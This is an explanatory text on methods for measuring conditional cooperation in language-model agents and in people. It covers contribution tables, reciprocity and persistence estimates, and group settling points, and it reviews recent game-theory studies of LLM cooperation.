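Such a test takes little compute compared with model training. With the standard error of 0.04 calculated earlier for eleven rows and 20 draws each, the difference between two slopes has a standard error of about 0.06, so a change in slope of 0.12 would be two standard errors from zero. Testing both checkpoints would take 440 short conversations. Repeating the training is harder, but two checkpoints from one run only show what happened in that run. Another run with the same method but a different random start could end with a different schedule, so five separately trained pairs would be better evidence about a training method than a thousand more draws from one pair.

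## Estimating types from rounds of play

Often there is no contribution table. A company may have only logs of agents working together, and a researcher may want to reuse data from games that someone else has published. These records show what a player did after each round, so they give some information about how it responds to others. But the player's own choices helped determine which situations it faced, and some situations may have come up rarely or never.

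### Two players and four probabilities

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, and for each of them a researcher can count how often the player cooperated in the next round. In the notation below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's, so p(CD) is the chance of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, split the four probabilities into separate effects, of which two matter most here:

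reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] / 2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] / 2

Reciprocity is how much a player's cooperation rises when the partner's last move changes from defection to cooperation, averaged over the player's own two possible last moves. Persistence is how much it rises when the player's own last move changes from defection to cooperation. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence.

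Suppose an agent makes 160 decisions, 40 after each of the four outcomes. It cooperates 36 times after mutual cooperation, 24 times after only its partner defected, 12 times after only it defected, and 4 times after mutual defection. Its estimated probabilities of cooperating are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reciprocity is (0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, and persistence is (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. The agent responds to its partner's last move, but its own last move has about twice as large an effect.

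Affonso's labels are based on a simpler comparison, which uses only the agent's cooperation rates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. This can badly overstate reciprocity. If the same agent's moves mostly match its partner's, 80 decisions might follow mutual cooperation, 80 mutual defection and 20 each mixed outcome. The agent would then cooperate 78% of the time after its partner cooperated and 20% after its partner defected, a gap of 58 points, although its reciprocity is still 0.25. Tit-for-tat partners can also cause this error. They copy the agent's earlier moves, so an agent that keeps repeating itself seems to follow them.

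Another common shortcut, measuring reciprocity as p(CD) − p(DC), errs in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues point out that this difference equals persistence minus reciprocity. In the example it is 0.3, which would wrongly suggest that the agent rewards defection.

### Five models playing copies of themselves

Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games with an announced length of ten rounds, in which each of five commercial models played only against itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. It came in five languages and included one line assigning a character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best move unchanged.

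| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Cooperation, lowest to highest across the ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 37% to 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 44% to 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 68% to 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 40% to 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 27% to 91% |

All five models tended to repeat their own previous move more than to copy their partner's. Qwen3-235B cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. The result is doubtful only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a margin of 0.046 and a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.092.

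Part of this persistence probably comes from the line of character. The estimates pool games from both versions of the prompt, so a player that cooperates steadily under one and defects steadily under the other will appear to repeat itself even if its choices don't depend on its last move. Qwen3-235B's cooperation rate differed between the two versions by 68 points at the eight larger scales. If it cooperated in 77% of rounds under one version and 9% under the other, and chose each move independently, the pooled data would still show a persistence of about 0.47. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gap was about 21 points, the same calculation gives roughly 0.045, which is as large as its whole margin. Estimating the probabilities separately for each prompt would avoid the problem.

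Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at every scale. Han and colleagues do not determine the cause. These models may have treated the penalties as rewards. Cooperating carries the larger number whatever the partner does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish player who misread penalties as rewards would cooperate. Such a mistake would make the cooperation rates meaningless, but it would not affect the comparison between reciprocity and persistence, because swapping the labels for cooperation and defection throughout changes neither measure.

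A type estimated from old logs may not hold at a different scale, as the last column of the table shows. The ten scales are the same game in theory, but Grok 4.20 mostly defected at the smallest scale and mostly cooperated at the larger ones.

### Matching games to named strategies

A researcher can also identify which known strategy a whole game most resembles, instead of estimating probabilities. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained programs to do this on simulated games played by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. Some of the simulated players departed from their strategy 5% of the time. The researchers then used the program that recognised the strategies best to label games played by language models.

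The same study added a three-player public goods game. The models were told there would be ten rounds. In each round, a model either contributed 10 or kept it, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Contributing lowered a player's own payoff by 0.33 at the highest multiplier and by 6.33 at the lowest. In both the two-player and three-player games, the models' cooperation depended on the incentives and on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese, and they defected more near the end.

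The simulated games all had two players, so the labels are hard to apply to games with three. If one of the other two members contributes and the other doesn't, tit-for-tat has no single move to copy. One version of the strategy could contribute when at least one other member did, and another only when both did. These versions can be told apart only when the other two members make different choices, which may seldom happen if all three are copies of one model.

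Even with two players, the program has to choose one of the strategies it knows. Han and colleagues used a similar program but also checked whether any of the four strategies fitted each game exactly. They found no exact fit for 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. The program was 98% accurate on simulated games when players made few mistakes, but 81% accurate when they made a wrong move in 20% of rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from their nearest strategy in about 20% of rounds, so their labels are especially weak. Reporting the probabilities is safer because it does not force a player into a category.

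### Groups

In a group game with variable contributions, the counterpart of the four probabilities is a regression:

contribution = a + b × (others' average last round) + c × (own contribution last round) + error

Here b measures the response to the others and corresponds to the slope in a contribution table, while c measures persistence. Leaving out the second term would repeat the mistake of the simple comparison between two players.

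A large human experiment shows how uncertain b can be. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) recruited 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras, who played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras per round. The experimenters doubled the group's contributions and divided them equally, giving each player the usual return of 0.4 per lempira contributed. Players did not know the number of rounds. Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6.

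In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between people, groups and villages, c was 0.126 and b was indistinguishable from zero. By this estimate, the villagers hardly responded to one another. Papamichalis and colleagues then estimated b a second way. They used the others' average from two rounds back to predict last round's average, and related only the predicted part to what each person gave. They also removed each person's usual level and anything that affected the whole village in that round. This gave a b of about 1, which means people matched the others almost exactly.

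The second method is meant to remove disturbances that can hide a real response. But it works only if the older average affects a person solely through the more recent one, and a villager who remembers what the group did two rounds ago violates this condition. The same data can therefore yield estimates from almost no response to full matching, depending on assumptions that the data cannot settle. Estimating the slope from a contribution table requires no such assumptions, because the researcher sets the others' average.

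### The people who fit no type

Classifications based on play usually leave many people outside the main types. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) lists earlier studies in which between 18.5% and 32% of people were classed as "confused", "various" or noisy. In Zurich, where the students filled in tables, only three of 44 (7%) fell outside the three main types.

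The remainder is so large partly because ten rounds give only nine pairs of a contribution and the previous average. Suppose that in the Honduran game the others' average varies by about 1.5 lempiras within a group, and a person's contributions scatter by 2.5 around her own rule. The standard error of her slope is then about 2.5 / (√9 × 1.5) = 0.56, which is too large to distinguish a person who gives half as much as the others from one who ignores them. A hump is even harder to detect, because the group has to reach high contributions before the player can respond by giving less.

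In their own analysis of 2,938 people, Hausladen and colleagues clustered contribution paths by shape, so two people who stop cooperating in different rounds can still belong to the same cluster. They then modelled each player as moving between a cooperative and a defecting intention. They classified 21.4% of people as "Switchers", who changed intention in nearly half of all rounds and responded only weakly to their group.

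Hausladen and colleagues regard switching as a distinct way of deciding. The evidence for this is thin, since someone who tossed a coin every round would also change direction half the time and ignore the group. Switchers made up 41% of people in games of seven rounds, 34% in ten, 10% in twenty and none in thirty. Some of them may have been undecided people who settled down later, but longer records also make it easier to recognise a steady rule.

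The number of types also depends on the method. Papamichalis and colleagues divided the Honduran villagers into two groups, which separated the players more clearly than any division into three to six. A separate model of their play described a low state with an average contribution of 4.1 lempiras and a high state with 9.1. Players in the low state had a 99.1% chance of staying there in the next round, and players in the high state had a 97.4% chance. These states help predict who will keep giving, but a person in the high state could be an unconditional cooperator or a conditional one in a generous group.

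### Beliefs, reputation and copies

The regression uses last round's average in place of what the player expects this round. If a model gives exactly what it expects the others to give, but always expects 10 tokens, b is zero and the model looks like an unconditional cooperator. Researchers who are still running the games can ask the model what it expects in every round, although asking may change how it plays. They can't fix the problem in old logs.

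Reputation creates the opposite error, because a selfish player who gives only to keep the others giving can look like a reciprocator. One study listed by Hausladen and colleagues applied the same method to people in fixed groups and people in groups that changed at random. It classified 58% as reciprocators in the fixed groups but only 25% in the changing ones, while the share of strategic, self-interested players rose from 9% to 52%. More than half of the apparent reciprocity in fixed groups may therefore depend on meeting the same people again. Mixing the groups after every round removes much of this motive. Looking only at an announced final round does too, but it leaves one decision per game.

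Copies of one model can play too much alike for the regression to work, which rarely happens in human groups. If four copies all give 10 tokens in every round, the others' average never changes and b cannot be estimated at all. If their contributions rise and fall together, each player's own last contribution is nearly the same as the others' average, and the regression can't separate b from c. Two-player games can also produce too little variation. Han and colleagues had to drop 38 of their 250 combinations of model, language and scale from part of the analysis because one of the four outcomes had occurred fewer than 30 times.

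If we ignore the player's own last contribution, the formula for the standard error of a slope also applies here. If a player's contributions scatter by 2 tokens around its rule, and the average contribution of its copies varies by only 0.5 tokens over 100 rounds, the standard error of b is 0.4, which is too large to be useful. Scripted partners solve this by making the average vary more. If a program makes the partners give 2, 10 or 18 tokens each, equally often, the average varies by 6.5 tokens and the standard error falls to about 0.03.

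The script should hold each contribution level for several rounds before jumping to another. If the partners' contributions changed at random every round, last round's average would not help predict the next one, and a conditional cooperator with sensible expectations would stop responding to it. The jumps also help separate b from c, because the others' average moves while the player's own last contribution still reflects the old level. Scripted partners do not remove the reputation motive, because a model that does not know about the script may still contribute in order to influence them.

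### Planted cooperators in groups of ten

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, studied groups of ten in which none, one or two members were scripted programs that always gave everything. The rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters asked these models for their beliefs, and the models decided what share of their wealth to contribute. The experimenters tripled the pot, so each unit contributed returned 0.3 units to each member. Earnings carried over to the next round. Members saw each individual's contribution in half of the groups and only the average in the other half.

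Without planted cooperators, the share that models contributed fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round in the baseline condition. One planted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. The models' contributions thus depended on the number of planted cooperators, as conditional cooperation predicts.

Hu and colleagues interpret their results less favourably, concluding that the models exploited the generous members. They divided each contribution into three parts: the others' average contribution, the error in the model's belief about that average, and the difference between the model's contribution and its belief. With two planted cooperators, beliefs fell a further 5.0 points below the true average, and contributions fell a further 4.1 points below beliefs.

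But the two programs raise the others' average even if no model changes its behaviour. If every model gives 50%, the others' average is also 50% in a group without planted cooperators. With two of them, the other nine members average (2 × 100 + 7 × 50) / 9, or 61%. A model that still gives 50% is now 11 points below the others, more than the two effects' total of 9.1 points. The shortfall may therefore come from how the average is calculated, so it is weak evidence of exploitation.

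After the ten rounds, the models played once with nine strangers, with no planted cooperators and no record of what the strangers had given before. Models from groups with planted cooperators generally gave no more than the rest, though GPT-4.1 gave more if it had been in a group with two planted cooperators and had seen individual contributions. Hu and colleagues take the general lack of carry-over as a sign that the models had adopted no lasting norm. But a conditional cooperator whose rule never changed should also give no more, since it has no reason to think that strangers will be as generous as its old group. In this single round, which measures unconditional contribution, DeepSeek V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

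### Llama 4 in a human network experiment

Even when a model cooperates as often as people do on average, it may follow different rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which more than 1,200 people had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each player chose one move per round for all neighbours at once. A player earned 7 from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. Everyone had 4 neighbours in one network and between 2 and 16 in the other.

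The researchers first tried nine open models on the regular network. The models' cooperation rates differed greatly, and the researchers ran the full comparison only on Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. Its averages therefore resemble people's partly because they chose it for that resemblance. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation, across players, of the share of rounds in which each player cooperated.

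| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
| Regular, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

Llama 4 also reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off, but its players were too similar in three of the four conditions. If identical players each cooperated at random 29% of the time, their cooperation rates would have a spread of about 6 points after 50 rounds, so a spread of 7 points suggests that any lasting differences in disposition were small. The spread was wider in the fourth condition, the uneven network with fixed neighbours, but the players' different positions in the network may explain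 this without any difference in disposition. Varying the temperature at random between players did not widen the spread on the regular network, and Qwen3-32B produced a similarly narrow spread.

Llama 4 and people differed more in their conditional rules than in their averages. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on the person's own last move. Llama 4's response was often steeper and nonlinear. On the regular network with fixed neighbours, its response after defecting ran in the opposite direction to people's. After cooperating, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points.

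Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some of the Llama 4 players with programs that chose at random, because some people in the original experiment may have done so. They focused on a version with 20% random players, but on the regular network, replacing half of the players brought the simulation closer to people in how cooperation changed over time, how much players varied, and the rules after both cooperation and defection. With 90% random players, the typical error in the rule after cooperation was only 3.5 points, even though the random players did not respond to their neighbours.

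## Testing whether elicited types predict play

A contribution schedule records what a player would do in imagined situations, and the same behaviour in actual play can have several explanations, so comparing the two is more informative than using either alone. Economists have done this by collecting a schedule from each person, watching the same person play, and checking how well the schedule predicts their play. Nobody appears to have published the whole test for a language model, but a few recent studies have tried parts of it.

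### Reading a person's table at her stated belief

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 Zurich students complete both parts of the test. The students filled in the usual 21-row table, for groups of four with a return of 0.4. They also played ten rounds, with a computer reshuffling the groups each round so that nobody could build a reputation with particular partners. In each round they guessed the other three members' average contribution and earned a little extra if they were close. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

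A student's table and her belief about what the others will give together yield an exact prediction of her contribution. If she expects 8 tokens from the others and her row for 8 contains a 5, she should give 5. Based on their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders and 12% were hump-shaped contributors, while 10% fitted no type. The slopes and average entries were similar in both orders, so ten rounds of play had not visibly changed what people wrote.

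The tables loosely predicted play. Students with steeper tables made contributions that also rose more steeply with their beliefs during the ten rounds, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The correlation between the average table entry and the average contribution was 0.40. Of the students, 14% gave nothing in any of the ten rounds, fewer than the 23% whose tables contained only zeros.

Leaving out the students who fitted no type, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated

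contribution = −0.32 + 0.44 × (table entry at the stated belief) + 0.55 × (stated belief)

People gave an amount between their table entry and what they expected others to give. If the tables predicted perfectly, the weight on the table entry would be 1 and the weight on the belief 0. By this formula, a student who expects others to give 10 tokens and whose table entry for 10 is 5 gives a little over 7. Since most people's tables specify giving less than others do, they gave more in play than their tables specified, as Columbus and Böhm also found. The table entry and the belief together explained 38% of the variation in contributions, slightly less than the 42% to 55% in the experiments of Gächter and Marino Fages.

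The tables predicted play better in later rounds. From rounds 1 to 5 to rounds 6 to 10, the weight on the table entry rose from 0.39 to 0.61, and the weight on the belief fell from 0.58 to 0.38. When Fischbacher and colleagues compared tables with direct play in 2012, they also found that most inconsistencies came early in a repeated game, and that behaviour was fairly consistent later on and in single games. People may give more at first, hoping to raise everyone's expectations. Researchers testing a model should therefore start with single games, where this motive is absent, and should not treat a poor fit in the opening rounds of a longer game as proof that the table is wrong.

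### Why people's contributions fall

The students' contributions started at about 8 tokens on average and fell by 0.64 tokens per round. Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know whether people had grown more pessimistic or whether their preferences were responsible. They first estimated how beliefs changed from round to round:

belief now = 0.12 + 0.57 × (own last belief) + 0.42 × (others' last contribution)

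People moved a bit less than halfway from their old belief towards what they had just seen. The economists then replaced the students with simulated players and varied the rules they followed. When all players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens, and even under a strict reading of the belief formula they could fall by no more than 14% over the game. When the players used the students' real tables and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, cooperation collapsed faster than it had in the laboratory. When they used the tables with the slower belief formula, and their contributions depended on both table and belief as the students' had, the decline was very close to the real one.

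Beliefs therefore fell because contributions fell, and contributions fell because most people give a little less than they expect from others. The decline did not require free riders. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds.

The simulation fits less well than it appears to. Its weights came from the same ten rounds it reproduced, so it did not forecast new behaviour. It also fitted averages much better than individual choices, for which the rank correlation between simulated and actual contributions was 0.46.

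*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* instead attributes the decline mainly to people learning what benefits themselves. Fischbacher and Gächter mention an older finding that contributions recovered when the experimenter restarted the game, which does not fit a pure learning account. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* reports a similar decline and recovery outside the laboratory, in group lending. The setting makes it unlikely that borrowers were simply becoming more strategic, and the study suggests that predictable changes in psychological state play a larger part than economists usually assume.

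A table can also go out of date. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites two studies in which types were stable over time. One measured the same people repeatedly over five months and found that the overall distribution hardly changed, though individuals were somewhat less stable. But *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) reports that a significant fraction of reciprocators became unconditional defectors during an anonymous repeated dilemma, while the reverse rarely happened. If preferences themselves shift in this way during a game, a table from before the first round will predict too much cooperation in the last.

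A language model's weights do not change during a game, but its context grows to include each round. After ten rounds with stingy partners, the model may fill in the same table less generously. The researcher can check this by asking for the table again at the end of the game, in the same conversation, and comparing it with tables from fresh conversations. For a model, starting a new conversation is equivalent to a restart. It removes the earlier rounds from the context, so contributions should recover fully unless the new prompt mentions the old game.

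### Where a schedule leads when copies meet

Even before any play, a schedule implies a path for a group of copies. Suppose four copies have the same straight-line schedule, with intercept a and slope b, and each expects the others to repeat what they have just given. Then

next contribution = a + b × current contribution

The group stops changing when the next contribution equals the current one. Writing c for that amount gives c = a + b × c, and therefore

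settling point = a / (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 20. In each round the group covers a fraction 1 − b of the remaining distance to this point.

| Intercept | Slope | Start | Next three rounds | Settling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 10 | 5.7, 3.2, 1.9 | 0 |
| 4.3 | 0.57 | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| 4.3 | 0.57 | 2 | 5.4, 7.4, 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.96 | 0.425 | 8 | 4.4, 2.8, 2.1 | 1.7 |

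Members of the first three groups respond equally strongly to one another's contributions, yet contributions collapse in one group, stay level in another and rise in the third. The last row uses the average table of Fischbacher and Gächter's students, who by this calculation should end up giving less than 2 tokens each.

When players update their beliefs slowly, the group takes longer to settle but settles at the same point. If players move their beliefs 42% of the way towards the last contribution, as the students roughly did, a group with a slope of 0.57 closes only 18% of the remaining distance per round instead of 43%.

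This matters for Teo, whose largest model had a slope close to people's but kept its contributions roughly level, whereas people's fell. The two findings conflict only if the model's intercept is low. Teo does not report intercepts, but if a group has settled at some contribution, the intercept must equal that contribution times 1 − b, where b is the slope. The table below gives the implied intercepts for Teo's three models, using the slope averaged over the five temperatures and the final-round contribution of the instruction-tuned model with neutral wording.

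| Qwen 2.5 model | Average slope | Final-round contribution | Intercept needed for level play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.18 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| 7B | 0.28 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| 32B | 0.56 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

Anyone with Teo's raw answers could check these predicted intercepts in the row where the others give nothing. If the 32B model gave about 3.6 tokens there, its schedule explains its steady contributions, and we need not suppose that it fails to revise its beliefs. If it gave nothing, its contributions should have drifted towards zero, and something other than the schedule must have kept them up. The calculation is rougher for the 7B model, because its average schedule probably contains a jump or a bend.

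If a schedule is not a straight line, its settling points are the rows in which the model gives exactly what the others give, and there may be several. The symmetric hump in the earlier example matches the others up to 10 tokens and then gives 20 minus their average, so every amount up to 10 is a settling point. Four such players who start at 10 stay at 10, but if they start at 16, they all drop to 4 in the next round and stay there. A more generous start can therefore leave them worse off, which would not happen in a group of ordinary conditional cooperators, such as exact matchers, who stay wherever they start.

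When the slope is steep, it is also better to find these rows directly than to calculate them from a fitted line. With an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.8 gives a settling point of 5 tokens and a slope of 0.9 gives 10, so a small error in the slope can double the forecast.

When a model's draws are of different types, each mix of types in a group needs its own forecast. For example, one model matches the others in half of its draws and gives nothing in the rest. If its matchers start at 10, each matcher in a group with one free rider sees an average of 6.7 from the others and gives that in the next round, then 4.4 in the round after. With two free riders, the matchers drop from 10 to 3.3 and then 1.1. Only groups with no free riders, one in sixteen, stay at 10. The averaged schedule has a slope of 0.5, so it would predict that contributions halve every round in every group, but this doesn't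 happen in any of them.

### Running the test on a model

The researcher first collects complete tables, unconditional contributions and beliefs under the same system prompt and settings as the later games. Before any game begins, she stores the tables, the classification rule and a written prediction for every possible belief. Otherwise, she could easily pick the row order or wording that best fits the play after seeing it.

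If the model's tables fall into several types, the prediction should give the probability of each contribution instead of an average. The researcher must also check whether an agent keeps the type it shows in the first round. It probably will if its own earlier moves remain in the conversation, since models tend to repeat themselves, but an agent that sees only a summary of the others' moves could draw a new type each round.

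Scripted partners whose contributions jump between levels are the best place to begin, because they test widely separated parts of the model's table. Games with live partners, such as copies of the model or other companies' models, come later. They are closer to real use but much harder to predict, since an error in one round changes what every player sees in the next.

Asking for beliefs is easier with a model than with people. Before each round, a program can copy the conversation, ask the copy what it expects the others to give, and let the original play on without seeing the question, so that asking cannot influence the contribution. The stated belief and the contribution come from different random draws, however, so it helps to ask several copies and average their answers.

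With beliefs on record, the researcher can split each forecasting error into two parts:

contribution − forecast = (contribution − table entry at the stated belief) + (table entry at the stated belief − table entry at the forecast belief)

Suppose a model's table matches the others' contributions exactly, and the researcher forecasts that the model will expect the others to give 12 tokens and will therefore give 12 itself. In the game, the model expects only 7 but gives 9. The forecast contribution is 3 tokens too high because the researcher overestimated the model's belief by 5 tokens, while the model gave 2 more than its table implies. Someone who looked only at the 3-token error would wrongly conclude that the model was less cooperative than its table.

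### The forecasts that a schedule has to beat

An error of 2 tokens means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the model's average contribution in earlier games. Another is its last move, which is hard to beat in a steady game because, as Han and colleagues found, models often repeat their last move.

The rounds just after a script changes are therefore the most informative. For example, a model might have been giving 10 tokens to partners who also gave 10. When the partners drop to 2, the model predicts they will give 3 next, and its table lists a contribution of 3 for that prediction. Both alternatives still forecast 10. If the model then gives 4, the table is off by 1 token and the alternatives by 6. All three forecasts were right in the steady rounds before the change, so an average over the whole game would hide most of the table's advantage if the partners rarely changed.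 The researcher should report the rounds just after a change separately.

The stated belief provides a third competing forecast, that the model will contribute exactly what it expects the others to contribute on average. The Zurich students' play depended at least as much on their beliefs as on their table entries, and a model's might too. The table can predict better than this forecast only if it departs from exact matching somewhere. If a model copies the others' average in every row, the two forecasts are identical, and the test shows that the model is a conditional cooperator but not that the table was needed to find this out.

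A company choosing an agent that has not yet played does not know the model's average contribution or its last move. It can compare the table's forecast with the model's unconditional contribution, which takes one question instead of 21, and with the typical behaviour of other models. However orderly the table looks, it is not worth eliciting if it does not predict play with new partners better than the unconditional contribution does.

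Even if the table predicts play, the tests with changed payoffs are still needed to find out why the model gives. A model that matches numbers out of habit will probably do so in both the table and the game, so the table will predict its play very well.

One could also test whether models with steeper tables respond more steeply in play, but the number of models limits this test. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.4, about the figure for people, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.72, which is too wide to rule out that the tables are useless for predicting play. More draws per model would hardly narrow it. With so few models, it is much more informative to vary each model's partners and test whether its table predicts how its play changes.

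### Generous answers and selfish play in three models

In the closest existing study to this test, Abels and colleagues (October 2026) compared preferences elicited outside a game with choices made inside one for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They elicited preferences with fifteen instruments, ten established in economics and psychology and five of their own. In most, the model divided money between itself and another person or chose from a list of such divisions. In the others, it could give up money for an environmental cause, for instance by retiring permits to emit carbon dioxide.

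The games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about harvesting a shared resource that can run out. In each, the model played one to five rounds with a single scripted partner whose rule it knew, and received 10 tokens per round. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, which differed in length, payoffs, starting wealth and the partner's behaviour, and repeated 100 of them ten times.

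To compare the two sides, they described both with the same formula. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

value = M × [(1 − A) × own earnings + A × partner's earnings] − Q × (gap between the earnings) + V × (environmental outcome)

M, Q and V are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A measures altruism. At 0 only the agent's own earnings count, at 1 only the partner's count, and at 0.5 both count equally. The full model also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random slips, so that these would not be mistaken for selfishness or generosity.

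Without any instructions about what to value, all three models had an A of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks but close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment also fell, although less evenly, and the weight on equality was near zero throughout.

The difference in A is large enough to reverse the predicted choice. Suppose a token in the pot returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, a net loss of 0.6 for the giver. If only money matters, a player gives everything when A is above 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, and nothing when it is below. The elicited preferences therefore describe an unconditional cooperator, while those inferred from play describe a free rider.

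Poor planning over several rounds could explain a mismatch between elicited preferences and play, so Abels and colleagues used the preferences to predict outcomes only in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models' real choices earned them more than predicted. The gap was widest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept their own earnings high and left their partners with little. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly. Partners did better in the other two games, but this is not a sign of altruism, because a selfish player in those games also benefits from preventing a collective loss or from not overusing the resource.

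The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt told the models what to value. The researchers wrote 24 personas with different priorities. Those told to care only about themselves had an average A of 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the elicitation tasks, and those told to care only about the other's earnings had 0.93 and 0.96. The models can evidently carry a stated priority from one setting into another, though their default priorities did not carry over. Even stated priorities did not always carry over. Personas told to value only the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the resource game.

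### Transfer from one game to another

Abels and colleagues found that, across the personas, preferences inferred from one game generally predicted those inferred from another better than elicited preferences did. The advantage was clearest for the weights on money and the environment. It was small for altruism, the quantity closest to cooperation, and in Gemma and Qwen the elicited altruism values did about as well. Elicitation therefore ranked these personas correctly by altruism, even though it misjudged the level of altruism when the models had no persona.

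The researchers then used everything they had estimated in one game, including the habits and slips, to predict choices in another without any adjustment. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who pursues the persona's stated priorities without error. The transferred estimates matched or beat this benchmark's accuracy except for Qwen in the resource game and Muse when the estimates went from the resource game to the public goods game. Estimates from the collective-risk game predicted best, perhaps because that game shares the personal cost of giving with one of the other games and the threat of a collective loss with the other.

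The benchmark is rather weak for some of the comparisons. An ideal player almost never makes a second-best choice, so any score based on probabilities penalizes it heavily when a model makes one. The gains in plain accuracy are better evidence. Each persona and each game had only one wording. Abels and colleagues note that they did not test partners who adapt or whose rules are unknown.

The study is a reason for caution about elicitation in general, but it doesn't show that contribution tables fail, because none of its fifteen instruments was one. In a division task, the other person has done nothing that the model could repay or punish. A conditional cooperator might divide money evenly with such a stranger and still give nothing to a partner who gives nothing, and a contribution table is designed to measure that difference.

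Matching should still have shown up in the estimates. With returns of 0.4 and 0.8 and equal starting wealth, each token by which a player gives less than her partner widens the gap between their earnings by 1.4. Giving that token costs her 0.6. If she puts weight Q on equality and the rest on her own earnings, she gives more when 1.4 × Q exceeds 0.6 × (1 − Q), that is, when Q is above 0.3. She stops at her partner's contribution because giving more would put her behind. An exact matcher would therefore appear in the formula as a selfish player with a Q above 0.3, and the values near zero suggest that these models were not matching. The evidence is indirect because starting wealth varied between scenarios, and matching contributions does not equalise earnings when players start with unequal wealth.

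The paper could use its data to answer the question more directly. In some scenarios the partner always gave the same amount, and the prompt told the model what it was. A final round against such a partner is almost the same as one row of a contribution table, except that the model's answer counts in a game. Sorting these final-round choices by the partner's contribution would produce a schedule from play to compare with an ordinary table from the same three models.

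### Forecasting from five to ten scenarios

A short sample of a model's play may be enough to forecast its behaviour in new scenarios. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They used each model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51, and the best reached 0.70.

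An R² of 0.51 means that the forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour. The typical error is 30% smaller than it would be if one always predicted the average, and at an R² of 0.70 it is 45% smaller. This accuracy is useful for a quick check before an agent goes into service, but much of the agent's behaviour remains unpredicted. In people, a table and a belief together predict behaviour about as well, although the two figures come from different games and are not strictly comparable.

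Like the transfers between games, this method predicts choices from other choices. It is not yet known whether a contribution table would predict better, but a small experiment could test this. Two researchers could each make ten calls to a model, one to ask for ten rows of the table and the other to observe ten decisions in play, and then forecast the same new games. The table covers situations that may not come up in ten decisions, while the sample of play includes the effect of anything that makes a model behave differently when its choice counts.

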